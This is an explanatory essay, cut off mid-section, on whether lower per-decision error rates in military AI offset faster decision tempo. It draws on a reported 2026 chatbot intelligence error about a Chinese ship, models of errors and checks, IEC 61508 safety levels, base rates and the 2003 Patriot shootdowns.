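# Whether lower error rates per decision offset faster decision-making in automated conflict

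## How a wrong decision in automated conflict can lead to escalation

Automated conflict is fighting, in the physical world or in computer networks, in which software does some of the work that soldiers and intelligence analysts once did alone. The software may detect an object, identify it, propose it as a target or, in some systems, fire on it. Navies and air-defence units have relied on such systems for decades. Machine learning has since spread to intelligence analysis and target selection, and in the last few years armed forces have also begun to use chatbots. Mistakes can cause escalation, which is the growth of a conflict in intensity or extent, for example from a standoff at sea to an exchange of fire. A more capable system may be less likely to err in each decision, but it also makes decisions more often and leaves people less time to step in.

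### The Chinese ship incident of 2026

The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident from spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran. After an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, the military began planning to intercept the ship.

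The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews, which summarized CNN's findings. The analyst had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) from government databases and misidentified the cargo.

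The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out. This step may have mattered as much as the mistake itself, because military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. Officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they later looked more closely. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, found the story believable. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always passed on assessments without explaining where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

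Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

This account rests on four sources whom CNN did not name, according to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP wire story. The outlets that retold CNN's report differ on how many sources supported each detail. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four sources for the move to intercept the ship but only two for the boarding party, while Ynetnews cites all four for both the boarding party and the aircraft. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about nearly starting a war is one person's judgement, and nobody has reported what Beijing would have done. Every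 outlet drew on the same CNN report, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

CNN could not establish what the ship carried, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, since a former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Other gaps matter more. Keating points out that CNN's report leaves unclear how the error came to light, and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that there is no information on what verification the document went through before it reached the people planning the operation. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the material. Special Operations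 Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and a US strike in Minab, Iran. In the Minab strike, a targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The senators' letter cites public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The account of the ship incident is credible but so far unconfirmed.

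### Decisions, checks and the point of no return

Even so, the incident is useful for defining some terms. A *decision* is one choice, by a person or a system, that can lead to a hostile act. The ship incident involved several decisions. The chatbot labelled the cargo, the analyst accepted and circulated the label, and commanders ordered preparations. An *error* is a wrong decision, and the *error rate* is the probability that a single decision is wrong. An early error can affect the decisions that follow. Commanders who prepare to stop a shipment of nuclear components may be responding reasonably to a report that is wrong because of an earlier error.

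An error rate can't be calculated from this incident because nobody has published how many similar queries analysts ran that spring or how many of the answers were right. One of CNN's sources said that it was not an isolated case, but that is not enough to estimate a rate.

*Tempo* is the number of decisions that people and systems make per unit of time. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to spread AI across the Pentagon, partly to raise its tempo. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the department's GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of those prompts presumably have no connection with any hostile act, so they are not decisions in the sense used here, but people cannot always tell in advance which ones are. A question about a cargo manifest may seem clerical, for example, even if aircraft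 later take off because of the answer.

A *check* is any review, by a person or a machine, that can stop or reverse a wrong decision. The late scrutiny of the report was a check, and it worked. Earlier, the analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the underlying intelligence, and the officers who received the report could have asked for its sources. Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without testing it against other information. That reading is plausible, but it assumes the analyst didn't test the answer before passing it on, and nobody has reported whether that is true. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before they use it in operations. The number of checks a report gets therefore depends on who handles it.

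The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can stop or undo a decision's effects. Aircraft in the air have not yet passed it, because they can turn back, as these presumably did. Boarding the ship would have passed it, because even if the United States had released the ship an hour later and apologised, the Chinese government could still have chosen to respond to the armed seizure. The point may come even before the act itself, if the other side sees the preparations and responds to them. An error that nobody catches before this point is an *uncorrected error*, and these are the errors that can escalate a conflict.

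Boarding a ship takes time because people have to plan it, assemble a team and move aircraft into place, and officials found the mistake during those preparations. Launching an interceptor missile or responding automatically to a cyberattack leaves a few seconds at most to catch an error. If the same wrong label had been attached to an incoming aircraft instead of a cargo, an automated system could have acted on it before anyone asked where the label came from.

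### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Strategists classify escalation by intent. In *deliberate escalation*, leaders choose to raise the stakes and accept the likely response. *Inadvertent escalation* also begins with an intended act, but the act crosses a threshold that the attacker did not recognise. For example, a commander might destroy a radar to clear a path for aircraft when the opponent also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. The strike goes as planned, but the opponent concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. *Accidental escalation* follows from an act that leaders did not intend, such as an air-defence battery shooting down an airliner that its software has classified as a bomber.

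Better recognition helps most with accidents. A system that tells airliners from bombers more reliably removes the cause of the shootdown. It would not have helped the commander in the radar example, because the software there would have identified the radar correctly. The commander did not understand how the opponent would see the loss of the radar. AI analysis might in principle supply that understanding too, but it would be much harder to test. A developer can test a classifier against thousands of aircraft whose identity is certain, whereas there are very few cases, and no agreed answers, for testing a prediction of what a nuclear-armed state will regard as intolerable. A low error rate in identifying aircraft is therefore poor evidence of how well a system can make such predictions.

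The Chinese ship does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Every order would have been intended, so one could call a boarding deliberate escalation, or inadvertent if the commanders misjudged how China would react. But they intended to stop a shipment of nuclear components, and on CNN's account they would have been boarding a ship that the chatbot had misread. For studying errors, it makes more sense to count such a boarding as accidental, because without the error there would have been no operation. A false belief can therefore cause accidental escalation if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it, even if no weapon malfunctions or fires by itself.

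### Where people stand in the process

Writers on military AI usually distinguish three kinds of human involvement. With a human *in the loop*, the system proposes each action and a person must approve it before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts by itself and nobody is in a position to approve or stop individual actions.

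Target selection generally has a human in the loop. Systems such as Maven Smart System, the command-and-control software that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, help find and recommend targets, and people authorise the strikes. How well this approval works as a safeguard varies a great deal. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that personnel in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify Hamas targets. In the United States, a person familiar with military policy told CNN that there is no real guidance on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

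Air-defence crews usually supervise automated systems, because an incoming missile may leave them only seconds to respond. The Phalanx gun on US warships can search for, track and fire on incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic mode, and the crew can break off the engagement. The Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode. Officers exercise much of their judgement beforehand, when they decide whether to turn on the automatic mode and which objects it should treat as threats. By the time the system fires, a supervisor who doubts its decision has very little information to judge it by.

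Cyber operations come closest to running without human involvement, at least for individual actions. Defensive programs block suspicious traffic within fractions of a second, without a person reviewing each case. People normally plan and approve the release of malicious code, but self-spreading code goes on to infect machines its creators never chose. Blocking traffic on one's own network is rarely a hostile act, so errors there carry little risk of escalation. However, a mistaken automatic response inside the opponent's network could be taken as an attack and provoke retaliation.

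These arrangements describe who authorises an act, but not who or what formed the belief behind the authorisation. By the usual classification, the ship incident had humans in the loop throughout, because people wrote the query, circulated the report, ordered the operation and called it off. The 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China said that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons also keeps the decision with people, but does not settle what software may have contributed to the assessment they rely on.

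Keating contrasts the ship incident with the case that defenders of human control usually have in mind. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computerised warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not pass it on. Petrov knew that the warning came from a machine, but the officers who read the report on the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a machine had produced it.

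### Accuracy against speed

Supporters of military AI argue that better recognition and analysis reduce mistakes, and therefore accidental escalation. People misread radar returns when they are tired or frightened, and analysts tend to find what they expect to find. A system that reads the same evidence more accurately prevents these errors, so no later check has to catch them. Speed may help as well. If software finishes in a minute an analysis that used to take a staff an hour, commanders can spend the rest of the hour questioning it. Staying slow also has a downside, since the Pentagon is pursuing military AI partly out of fear of falling behind China.

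Schneider's remark about bad intelligence officers also gives this side some support, since an analyst with a chatbot should be compared with the same analyst without one, who also makes mistakes. Keating doubts that human oversight is much of a remedy, but still repeats the experts' observation that overall errors decrease as systems become more automated. Someone on this side could also fairly say that the ship incident counts against one chatbot, perhaps badly used, and that a better one would have identified the cargo correctly.

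When automation saves analysts an hour, nothing obliges them to spend it on review. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, which suggests that at least some of the saved time goes into producing more reports.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, warns in *Army of None* (2018) that fast automated decisions could lead to a "flash war". He takes the term from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another. In a flash war, one side's system misreads something and acts, the other side's system responds, and the fighting is well under way before commanders on either side understand what set it off. No authority could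 halt two hostile armed forces the way a stock exchange can suspend trading when prices behave strangely.

This argument contains two claims. The first is that machine speed multiplies mistakes. A person who makes a bad call may notice the result and hesitate before the next one, whereas a faulty program repeats its error wherever the same conditions occur, until somebody intervenes. The second is that speed removes the pause in which somebody could intervene. Scharre's warning could hold even for a system more accurate than any human operator, so evidence of rising accuracy does not refute it.

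Two objections to Scharre are that no flash war has taken place, and that a market is an imperfect model for a conflict in which governments have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. The ship incident was not a flash war either, because people took every consequential step, no opposing system responded, and there was time to turn back. It supports a more modest worry, which one of CNN's sources put as "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The chatbot made it faster to produce an official-looking report, but as far as anyone has disclosed, nothing made it comparably faster to find out that the report was wrong.

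The two positions are compatible because supporters of military AI are talking about the chance of error in one decision, while Scharre is talking about the total number of errors and the time left to catch them. A system that errs half as often but makes ten times as many decisions will commit five times as many errors. Whether that makes the world more dangerous depends on how many of these errors a check stops before their effects become irreversible, and on how the opponent reacts to the rest. So the question is how far the error rate has to fall to make up for the added decisions and the lost time, and whether under some conditions, such as two automated forces facing each other, no achievable fall would be enough.

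## One formula for errors, decisions and chances to correct

As a rough rule, risk equals the error rate times the number of decisions, divided by the number of chances to correct. Under this rule, a system with half the error rate can make twice as many decisions, or undergo half as many checks, without adding to the risk. Multiplying the error rate by the number of decisions is sound, but dividing by the number of chances to correct is valid only under particular conditions. Outside those conditions, the rule can be wrong about whether a faster system is safer than a slower one.

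### How many errors to expect

If each of N decisions has the same chance p of being wrong, the expected number of errors is Np. A staff that makes 100 decisions a day with a 2% error rate will average two errors a day, though on some days it will make none and on others five.

Sometimes the more useful figure is the chance of at least one error. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all N are right is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the staff above, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. When p is small, this chance is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718, so it depends almost entirely on the product Np. An error rate of 2% over 100 decisions and one of 0.2% over 1,000 decisions give almost the same chance of at least one error.

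The expected number of errors is the better guide when each error does limited harm and the harms add up. If a single error could start a war, the chance of at least one error is the better guide, since a second would then hardly matter. The two figures are nearly equal when Np is small (0.08 expected errors means a 7.7% chance of at least one). They diverge as Np grows because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Going from two expected errors to four raises the chance of at least one only from 87% to 98%.

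If p never changes, the chance of at least one error approaches certainty as decisions accumulate. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) analyses this for a yearly risk of war. The eventual probability of war goes to 1 if the yearly risk is constant, but stays below 1 if the risk falls by a constant proportion every year. For example, with a constant risk of 1% a year, the cumulative probability passes 50% in 69 years, but if the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, it never exceeds about 9.5%. In automated conflict the yearly risk depends on the number of decisions, N, as well as p, so p has to fall proportionally faster than N grows for the yearly risk to shrink.

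### How many errors survive the checks

Let c be the catch rate, the share of errors that one check stops, and k the number of checks before the point of no return. The number of uncorrected errors is Np multiplied by the *surviving share*, the fraction of errors that all k checks miss. The relationship between the surviving share and k depends on what sets the deadline.

Suppose first that every decision passes through exactly k checks, as in an office where each report needs two signatures. If each check catches a fraction c of the errors, independently of the others, then k checks miss a fraction (1 − c)^k. At a catch rate of 80%, one check leaves 20% of the errors, two leave 4% and three leave 0.8%, so each additional check divides the remaining errors by five. Under the rough rule of dividing by k, a second check would only halve them, so the rule understates both the benefit of adding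 a check and the harm of losing one.

Often nobody knows when an error will pass the point of no return. An opponent who sees a mistaken deployment may respond within a minute or wait a month. The simplest model treats the point of no return as a random event that arrives after T hours on average and is equally likely to arrive in the next minute however long the error has already stood (an exponential waiting time). Checks also arrive at random, r per hour on average, so the average number before the point of no return is k = rT. Only a share c of the checks succeed, so successful checks arrive at a rate of cr per hour, while the point of no return arrives at a rate of 1/T per hour.

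The error survives if the point of no return comes before the first successful check. When two random processes of this kind run at the same time, the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of both rates. The surviving share is therefore (1/T) / (1/T + cr), and multiplying top and bottom by T gives 1/(1 + ck). For large ck, this is close to 1/(ck), which is the division in the rough rule with the catch rate added. At ck = 20, the exact share is 4.8% and the approximation gives 5%. At ck = 0.5, the approximation fails because it gives a share of 200%, while the exact share is 67%.

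In other situations the deadline is fixed, as when a missile will arrive in a set number of minutes. If checks still come at random, the number of successful checks before the deadline averages ck, and the chance that there are none is e^(−ck).

With five checks that each catch 80% of errors, ck = 4. If all five are certain to take place, 0.03% of the errors survive. If five is only the average number that fit before a fixed deadline, 1.8% survive. If the deadline is random, 20% survive, because some errors become irreversible almost at once, before any check, and a long average delay doesn't help with those.

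### False alarms and the minutes available

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives an example of the fixed deadline. It models how American or Russian leaders might launch missiles in response to a false alarm. In the model, false alarms arrive at random, and warning-system staff take a random time, averaging y minutes, to recognise an alarm as false. Leaders have w minutes before an incoming strike could prevent a coordinated reply. The share of alarms still unresolved at that deadline is e^(−w/y), which is the formula above with w/y in place of ck.

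Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) puts the most likely average time to resolve an alarm at 3.5 minutes. If the United States is prepared to launch on the evidence of a single type of sensor, its leaders most likely have about 20 minutes to decide when the apparent attack comes from land-based missiles, and a little over 3 minutes when it comes from submarines. With these values, 0.3% of the land-based alarms would remain unresolved at the deadline, compared with 40% of the submarine alarms. Staff resolve alarms equally fast in both cases, so this more than hundredfold difference comes entirely from the shorter deadline.

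Barrett and colleagues also estimated what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would lengthen the warning time without changing the frequency of false alarms. Their median estimate of the yearly probability of such a launch fell from 0.9% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 0.03% if leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis. These numbers are very uncertain (the 90% range for the 0.9% estimate runs from 0.02% to 7%), and they put more weight on trends than on particular values. But the direction of the effect follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the exact inputs.

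Adding a check can also leave less time for the others. Waiting until both satellites and radar report an attack rules out more false alarms than acting on one of them, but in Barrett and colleagues' inputs it uses about 5 of American leaders' 20 minutes. With a fixed deadline, so, k and the time for each check can't be chosen independently.

An error that outlasts the deadline does not always cause the disaster. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that under a policy of launching on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had already objected to an earlier model by two of those researchers because it treated retaliation as automatic once an alarm had stayed unresolved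 for too long. This left out the people who could still decide not to launch. The objection is fair, and Barrett and colleagues' model includes a separate probability that leaders launch. In the formula here, the final chance for a person to refuse should count as one more check, with its own unknown catch rate.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a staff makes 100 decisions a day with a 2% error rate, and every decision goes through two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors. The staff makes two errors a day on average. Together, the checks miss 4% of them, which leaves 0.08 uncorrected errors a day, or one every 12 or 13 days.

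An automated system that replaces the staff makes 2,000 decisions a day, twenty times as many, and errs in 0.2% of them, a tenth of the staff's error rate. It therefore makes four errors a day, twice as many as the staff. With one check, 0.8 of these errors get through each day, compared with 0.08 for the staff. With two checks, 0.16 get through, and with three, 0.032, so the system needs three checks to let through fewer errors than the staff.

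The table shows uncorrected errors per day. It also includes the same calculation for checks that arrive at random, using the average number of checks.

| | Exact number of checks | Fixed deadline, random checks | Random deadline, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2 checks | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| System, 1 check | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.22 |
| System, 2 checks | 0.16 | 0.81 | 1.54 |
| System, 3 checks | 0.032 | 0.36 | 1.18 |

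With three checks, the system does much better than the staff if the checks are certain to happen, but only slightly better if there is a fixed deadline, which may arrive before some errors are checked. If the deadline is random, the system does worse than the staff and would need an average of more than five checks to match them. The system's accuracy is the same in every column. The rough rule, which divides errors by checks, gives 1 for the staff and 1.33 for the system with three checks, so the staff also do better by that measure.

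To break even, a system must cut the error rate by a factor equal to the rise in the number of decisions multiplied by the rise in the share of errors that survive the checks. With exactly one check, the system makes twenty times as many decisions as the staff and five times the share of errors survives, so its error rate would have to be a hundredth of theirs, or 0.02%. With exactly two checks, an error rate of 0.1% would be enough to match the staff, and with exactly three, 0.5% would be enough.

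The extra check that keeps the system's errors down takes a lot of work. Nobody knows beforehand which decisions are wrong, so each check has to cover all of them. Two checks on 100 decisions are 200 reviews a day, and three checks on 2,000 decisions are 6,000. If a review takes two minutes, the daily reviewing work rises from under 7 hours to 200. An organisation that automates to save staff may not want to hire 25 more people to review the results. It could have machines do some of the reviewing, but how many errors they catch would depend heavily on whether they make the same mistakes as the system they review.

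### Why tempo can count twice

A faster tempo can both add decisions and reduce the number of checks each one gets, so the error rate per decision has to fall enough to offset both.

With a random deadline and ck = 4, a fifth of errors survive. Suppose tempo then rises by a factor of s = 10 and the effects of each decision arrive ten times sooner, but checks come no faster. The average number of successful checks before the point of no return drops from 4 to 0.4, and the share of errors that survive rises from 1/5 to 1/1.4, or 71%, which is about 3.6 times as high. At the same error rate per decision, there are also ten times as many errors per hour, so the number left uncorrected per hour rises by a factor of about 36. To break even, the error rate must fall by the same factor, for example from 2% to 0.056%.

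If the checks also speed up tenfold, ck stays at 4 and the surviving share stays at a fifth. Uncorrected errors per hour then rise only tenfold, so a tenfold fall in the error rate is enough to offset them. If checks become only five times as fast, the error rate must fall about 17-fold.

In general, to offset a speedup of s, the error rate per decision must fall by a factor of s(1 + ck)/(1 + ck/s). This factor is close to s when there were few successful checks before the speedup, because there were few to lose. It approaches s squared when checks were plentiful. For example, a process with ck = 100 that speeds up tenfold needs an error rate about 92 times lower. So the processes that people supervise most carefully lose the most safety when they speed up, at least when that safety comes from the checks and not from the accuracy of the decisions.

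Two assumptions in the main figure favor the faster system. The first is that each decision is still checked at the old rate, which requires ten times as many reviewers for ten times as many decisions. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each decision gets a tenth of the attention as well as a tenth of the time. Reviewers then catch only 4% of errors, and the error rate per decision must fall 48-fold. The second assumption is that the deadline is random. If it is fixed instead, the share of errors that go uncaught starts much lower, at 1.8%, but rises to 67%, so the error rate per decision must fall about 366-fold.

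This arithmetic counts errors per hour, but a faster conflict may also be shorter. If the higher tempo only means that the same 10,000 decisions take one day instead of ten, N does not change, and uncorrected errors over the whole conflict rise 3.6-fold rather than 36-fold. The choice of period therefore matters. The 3.6-fold figure does not apply if commanders use the added speed to make decisions they would otherwise never have made.

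### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers who design safety equipment ran into the same problem long ago. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems, such as a device that opens a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers call each occasion when the equipment has to act a *demand*. The standard rates equipment that faces no more than one demand a year by its average probability of failing on a demand. It rates equipment that acts more often, or all the time, by its average number of dangerous failures per hour. Both scales have four levels, of which level 4 is the strictest.

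| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 10 per billion |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 to 100 per billion |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 per billion |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 to 10,000 per billion |

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain why there are two scales. A device that rarely has to act can break down unnoticed, and the breakdown is harmless until the next demand, so the relevant measure is the chance that the device is in a failed state at that moment. If a device has to act constantly, a failure may lead directly to an accident, so the relevant measure is how often it fails. They also question why the border should lie at exactly one demand a year. That number has some basis, since according to the chipmaker Analog Devices the two scales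 give the same result at about one demand per 10,000 hours, a little over a year. Far above that frequency, a good score per demand is a poor guide to how often something goes wrong.

In the worked comparison, the two scales rank the staff and the system in opposite order. Per decision, the staff's 2% error rate falls in the range for level 1 and the system's 0.2% in the range for level 2, so the system looks ten times better. Per hour, the staff makes 0.08 errors before any check and the system makes 0.17, so the system looks about twice as bad. Both hourly rates are thousands of times above the highest rate that the hourly scale allows. IEC 61508 does not apply to judgements about targets, and the comparison is only meant to show that "99.8% accurate" is a figure per demand, which is not enough to work out how often errors will occur.

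Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces an explanation of how the two scales connect, from the body that publishes the standard: the rate of accidents equals the rate of demands times the average probability of failure on demand. For a reviewer, each wrong decision is a demand, and the probability of failure is 1 − c. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors fails on one demand in five, which is too often to qualify even for level 1. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% would together fail on one in 25, which would qualify.

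Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, work through a case that resembles the break-even condition. A drum in a process plant collects gas, and an electronic system must open its outlet when the pressure gets too high, with a mechanical device as backup. The tolerable rate is one failure to open in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the electronic system may fail on one demand in 200. With 20 demands a year, it may fail on only one in 2,000, which moves it from level 2 to level 3. The limit on failures per hour stays the same because it already includes the frequency of demands.

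The paper also calculates how much testing the lower failure probability would require. Operators find hidden faults by testing the equipment, and they would have to test it about 4 times a year with two demands a year and 36 times a year with 20. If the plant tolerated only a tenth as many accidents, 20 demands a year would require 359 tests. The paper treats such frequent testing as unrealistic, partly because the tests themselves wear out the equipment. Software does not wear out in this way, but the example shows that a required error rate can be impractical to achieve even when it is easy to calculate.

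*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains a limit of this parallel in detail. The standard's probability of failure on demand measures the fraction of time a device is unable to act. A program that runs normally but gives a wrong answer is always available, so its p is strictly a different quantity. The hourly scale avoids this problem if failures occur at random with a constant average frequency. The chapter also notes that the standard accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands. At that rate, a system making 2,000 decisions a day would still err about once every 50 days before any check.

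### What the formula assumes

All these results treat p as a constant. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that failure can still have a probability, since chance may determine which inputs the program meets. So p depends on both the program and its surroundings. If the inputs change, as they may when a crisis begins or an opponent starts to use decoys, p changes too, even if the program stays the same.

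Errors are also not always independent of one another. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares weapons that attack enemy radars and supposes that all of them share the same faulty targeting software. A missile that a pilot fires at a known radar flies for under five minutes, and the pilot can choose not to fire another. A loitering munition that searches for its own target stays up for more than two and a half hours, and it may be impossible to recall. A drone that could strike several radars without asking anyone could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. The software's error rate is the same for all three, but the damage depends on how fast the weapon acts and how long a person takes to intervene. Copies of the same program would also tend to fail at the same moment, which is very unlikely to happen with thousands of soldiers.

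The expected number of errors is Np whether or not the errors are independent, but repeated errors change how they arrive. An average of four errors a day could mean a few errors nearly every day or 100 errors at once every 25 days, and reviewers who can cope with the first pattern may not cope with the second. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* raises a related objection to repeated-trial arithmetic about war. It argues that human interactions are more like "loaded dice" than coin flips, since the risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been so high in 1962. The formula leaves out the possibility that people may become more careful after a fright.

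The catch rate c is also constant in the formula, although reviewers who face more decisions, or who come to trust a more accurate system, may catch a smaller share of its errors. Barrett and colleagues' model links p and c for a statistical reason. Fewer past false alarms mean less evidence that officers stop them reliably, so a fall in the number of alarms reduces the estimated risk less than proportionally. This link doesn't describe how officers behave, but it means that p and c can't always be estimated separately.

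Multiplying the miss rates of several checks is valid only if the checks are independent. Omron sets the same condition for multiplying demand rate by failure probability. If a single fault defeats every check at once, adding more checks cannot reduce the share of errors that get through below a certain minimum.

Finally, the formula counts each error once. That is reasonable for a mistake whose harm does not spread. But if an uncorrected error leads the opponent to retaliate, and that prompts a further response, Np counts only the original error.

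## Average error rates and rare, serious errors

An error rate is an average over all of a system's decisions, and most decisions are easy. For every aircraft that approaches a warship low and fast with its transponder off, the ship's software may classify thousands of airliners on their scheduled routes. If a new version of the software does better only on the airliners, its error rate can fall sharply while the mistakes most likely to escalate a conflict remain just as common.

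### Routine cases and crises

Suppose, for illustration, that 99.9% of a system's decisions are routine and that it gets 0.1% of these wrong. The other 0.1% of decisions come up in crises, when signals are ambiguous and the opponent does unfamiliar things, and the system gets 10% of those wrong. These numbers are enough to compare two ways of improving the system.

| Errors per million decisions | Routine | Crisis | Average error rate |
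|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 999 | 100 | 0.110% |
| Ten times better on routine cases | 100 | 100 | 0.020% |
| Ten times better in crises | 999 | 10 | 0.101% |

Cutting routine errors tenfold lowers the average error rate 5.5-fold but leaves all 100 crisis errors in place. Cutting crisis errors tenfold prevents 90 of them but lowers the average by only 8%. A buyer who compared the two versions by their averages would therefore choose the one that doesn't reduce crisis errors. If a crisis error does a thousand times as much harm as a routine one, cutting routine errors removes less than 1% of the total harm, while cutting crisis errors removes 89%.

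A *tail error* is a rare error with very large consequences, often made in unusual conditions. The average error rate can fall even while tail errors become more common. If the version that is ten times better on routine cases also got 20% of crisis decisions wrong instead of 10%, its average error rate would still be 3.7 times lower than the original's.

Under the break-even rule, a system whose error rate falls 5.5-fold can make 5.5 times as many decisions without making more errors in total, provided the checks work equally well before and after. But crisis errors rise from 100 to 550 if crisis decisions multiply along with the rest, and stay at 100 if all the added decisions are routine. How much they rise depends on why the system makes more decisions. Software that reclassifies every radar track once a second instead of once a minute adds decisions in crises as well as in quiet periods.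 A staff that uses a chatbot to write more routine reports may add few crisis decisions.

### False alarms and misses

A single error rate also combines *false alarms*, which mistake something harmless for a threat, with *misses*, which mistake a threat for something harmless. In air defence, a false alarm may lead a crew to shoot down an airliner, and a miss may let an attack sink their ship. Either can escalate a conflict, but a false alarm does so more directly because it can start violence where there was none.

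The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on the *base rate*, the proportion of all objects that really are threats. Suppose a system watches a million harmless tracks and ten real threats, and it raises a false alarm on 1 harmless track in 10,000. It will raise 100 false alarms. Even if it also detects all ten threats, 100 of its 110 alarms, or about 91%, will be false. In a heavy raid, with 1,000 threats among the same million harmless tracks, the same system would raise 1,100 alarms, and only about 9% would be false. A crew that learned to trust the alarms during the raid would usually be wrong to trust them in peacetime. Nuclear warning crews face the extreme case, since every warning of a large attack so far has been false.

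Most classifiers compute a score for how threatening an object looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats and causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To put numbers on this, assume that the scores of harmless tracks and of threats both follow bell curves of the same width, and that the average threat scores five standard deviations higher than the average harmless track. With the same million harmless tracks and ten threats, three possible thresholds give these results:

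| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Threats missed, on average | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 4 | 14% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million cuts total errors from 101 to 5. The average error rate falls about twentyfold, even though the system is no better at telling threats from harmless tracks and now misses four threats instead of one. Software that never raised an alarm would make only ten errors and would be 99.999% accurate by this measure.

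A real improvement in recognition pushes the two bell curves further apart. If the gap grows from five standard deviations to six, the system can keep its false-alarm rate at 1 in 10,000 and miss about 1% of threats instead of 10%, or it can keep missing about 10% and cut false alarms a hundredfold. The people who set the threshold decide how to use the improvement, and a commander who mainly fears being hit may use all of it to reduce misses. The system is then more accurate overall, but it is as likely as before to mistake a given airliner for an attacker.

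Decision theory offers a rule for setting the threshold. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and there is one threat for every 100,000 harmless tracks, a crew should act only on evidence that favours a threat by more than 100,000 to one. If they consider losing their ship a hundred times worse than shooting down a harmless aircraft, evidence of 1,000 to one is enough. But the rule requires the base rate, which nobody knows in a crisis because it depends on whether the other side is about to attack, and that is what commanders are trying to find out.

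### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system ran into these problems during the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. It was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot units fired at two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had misidentified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

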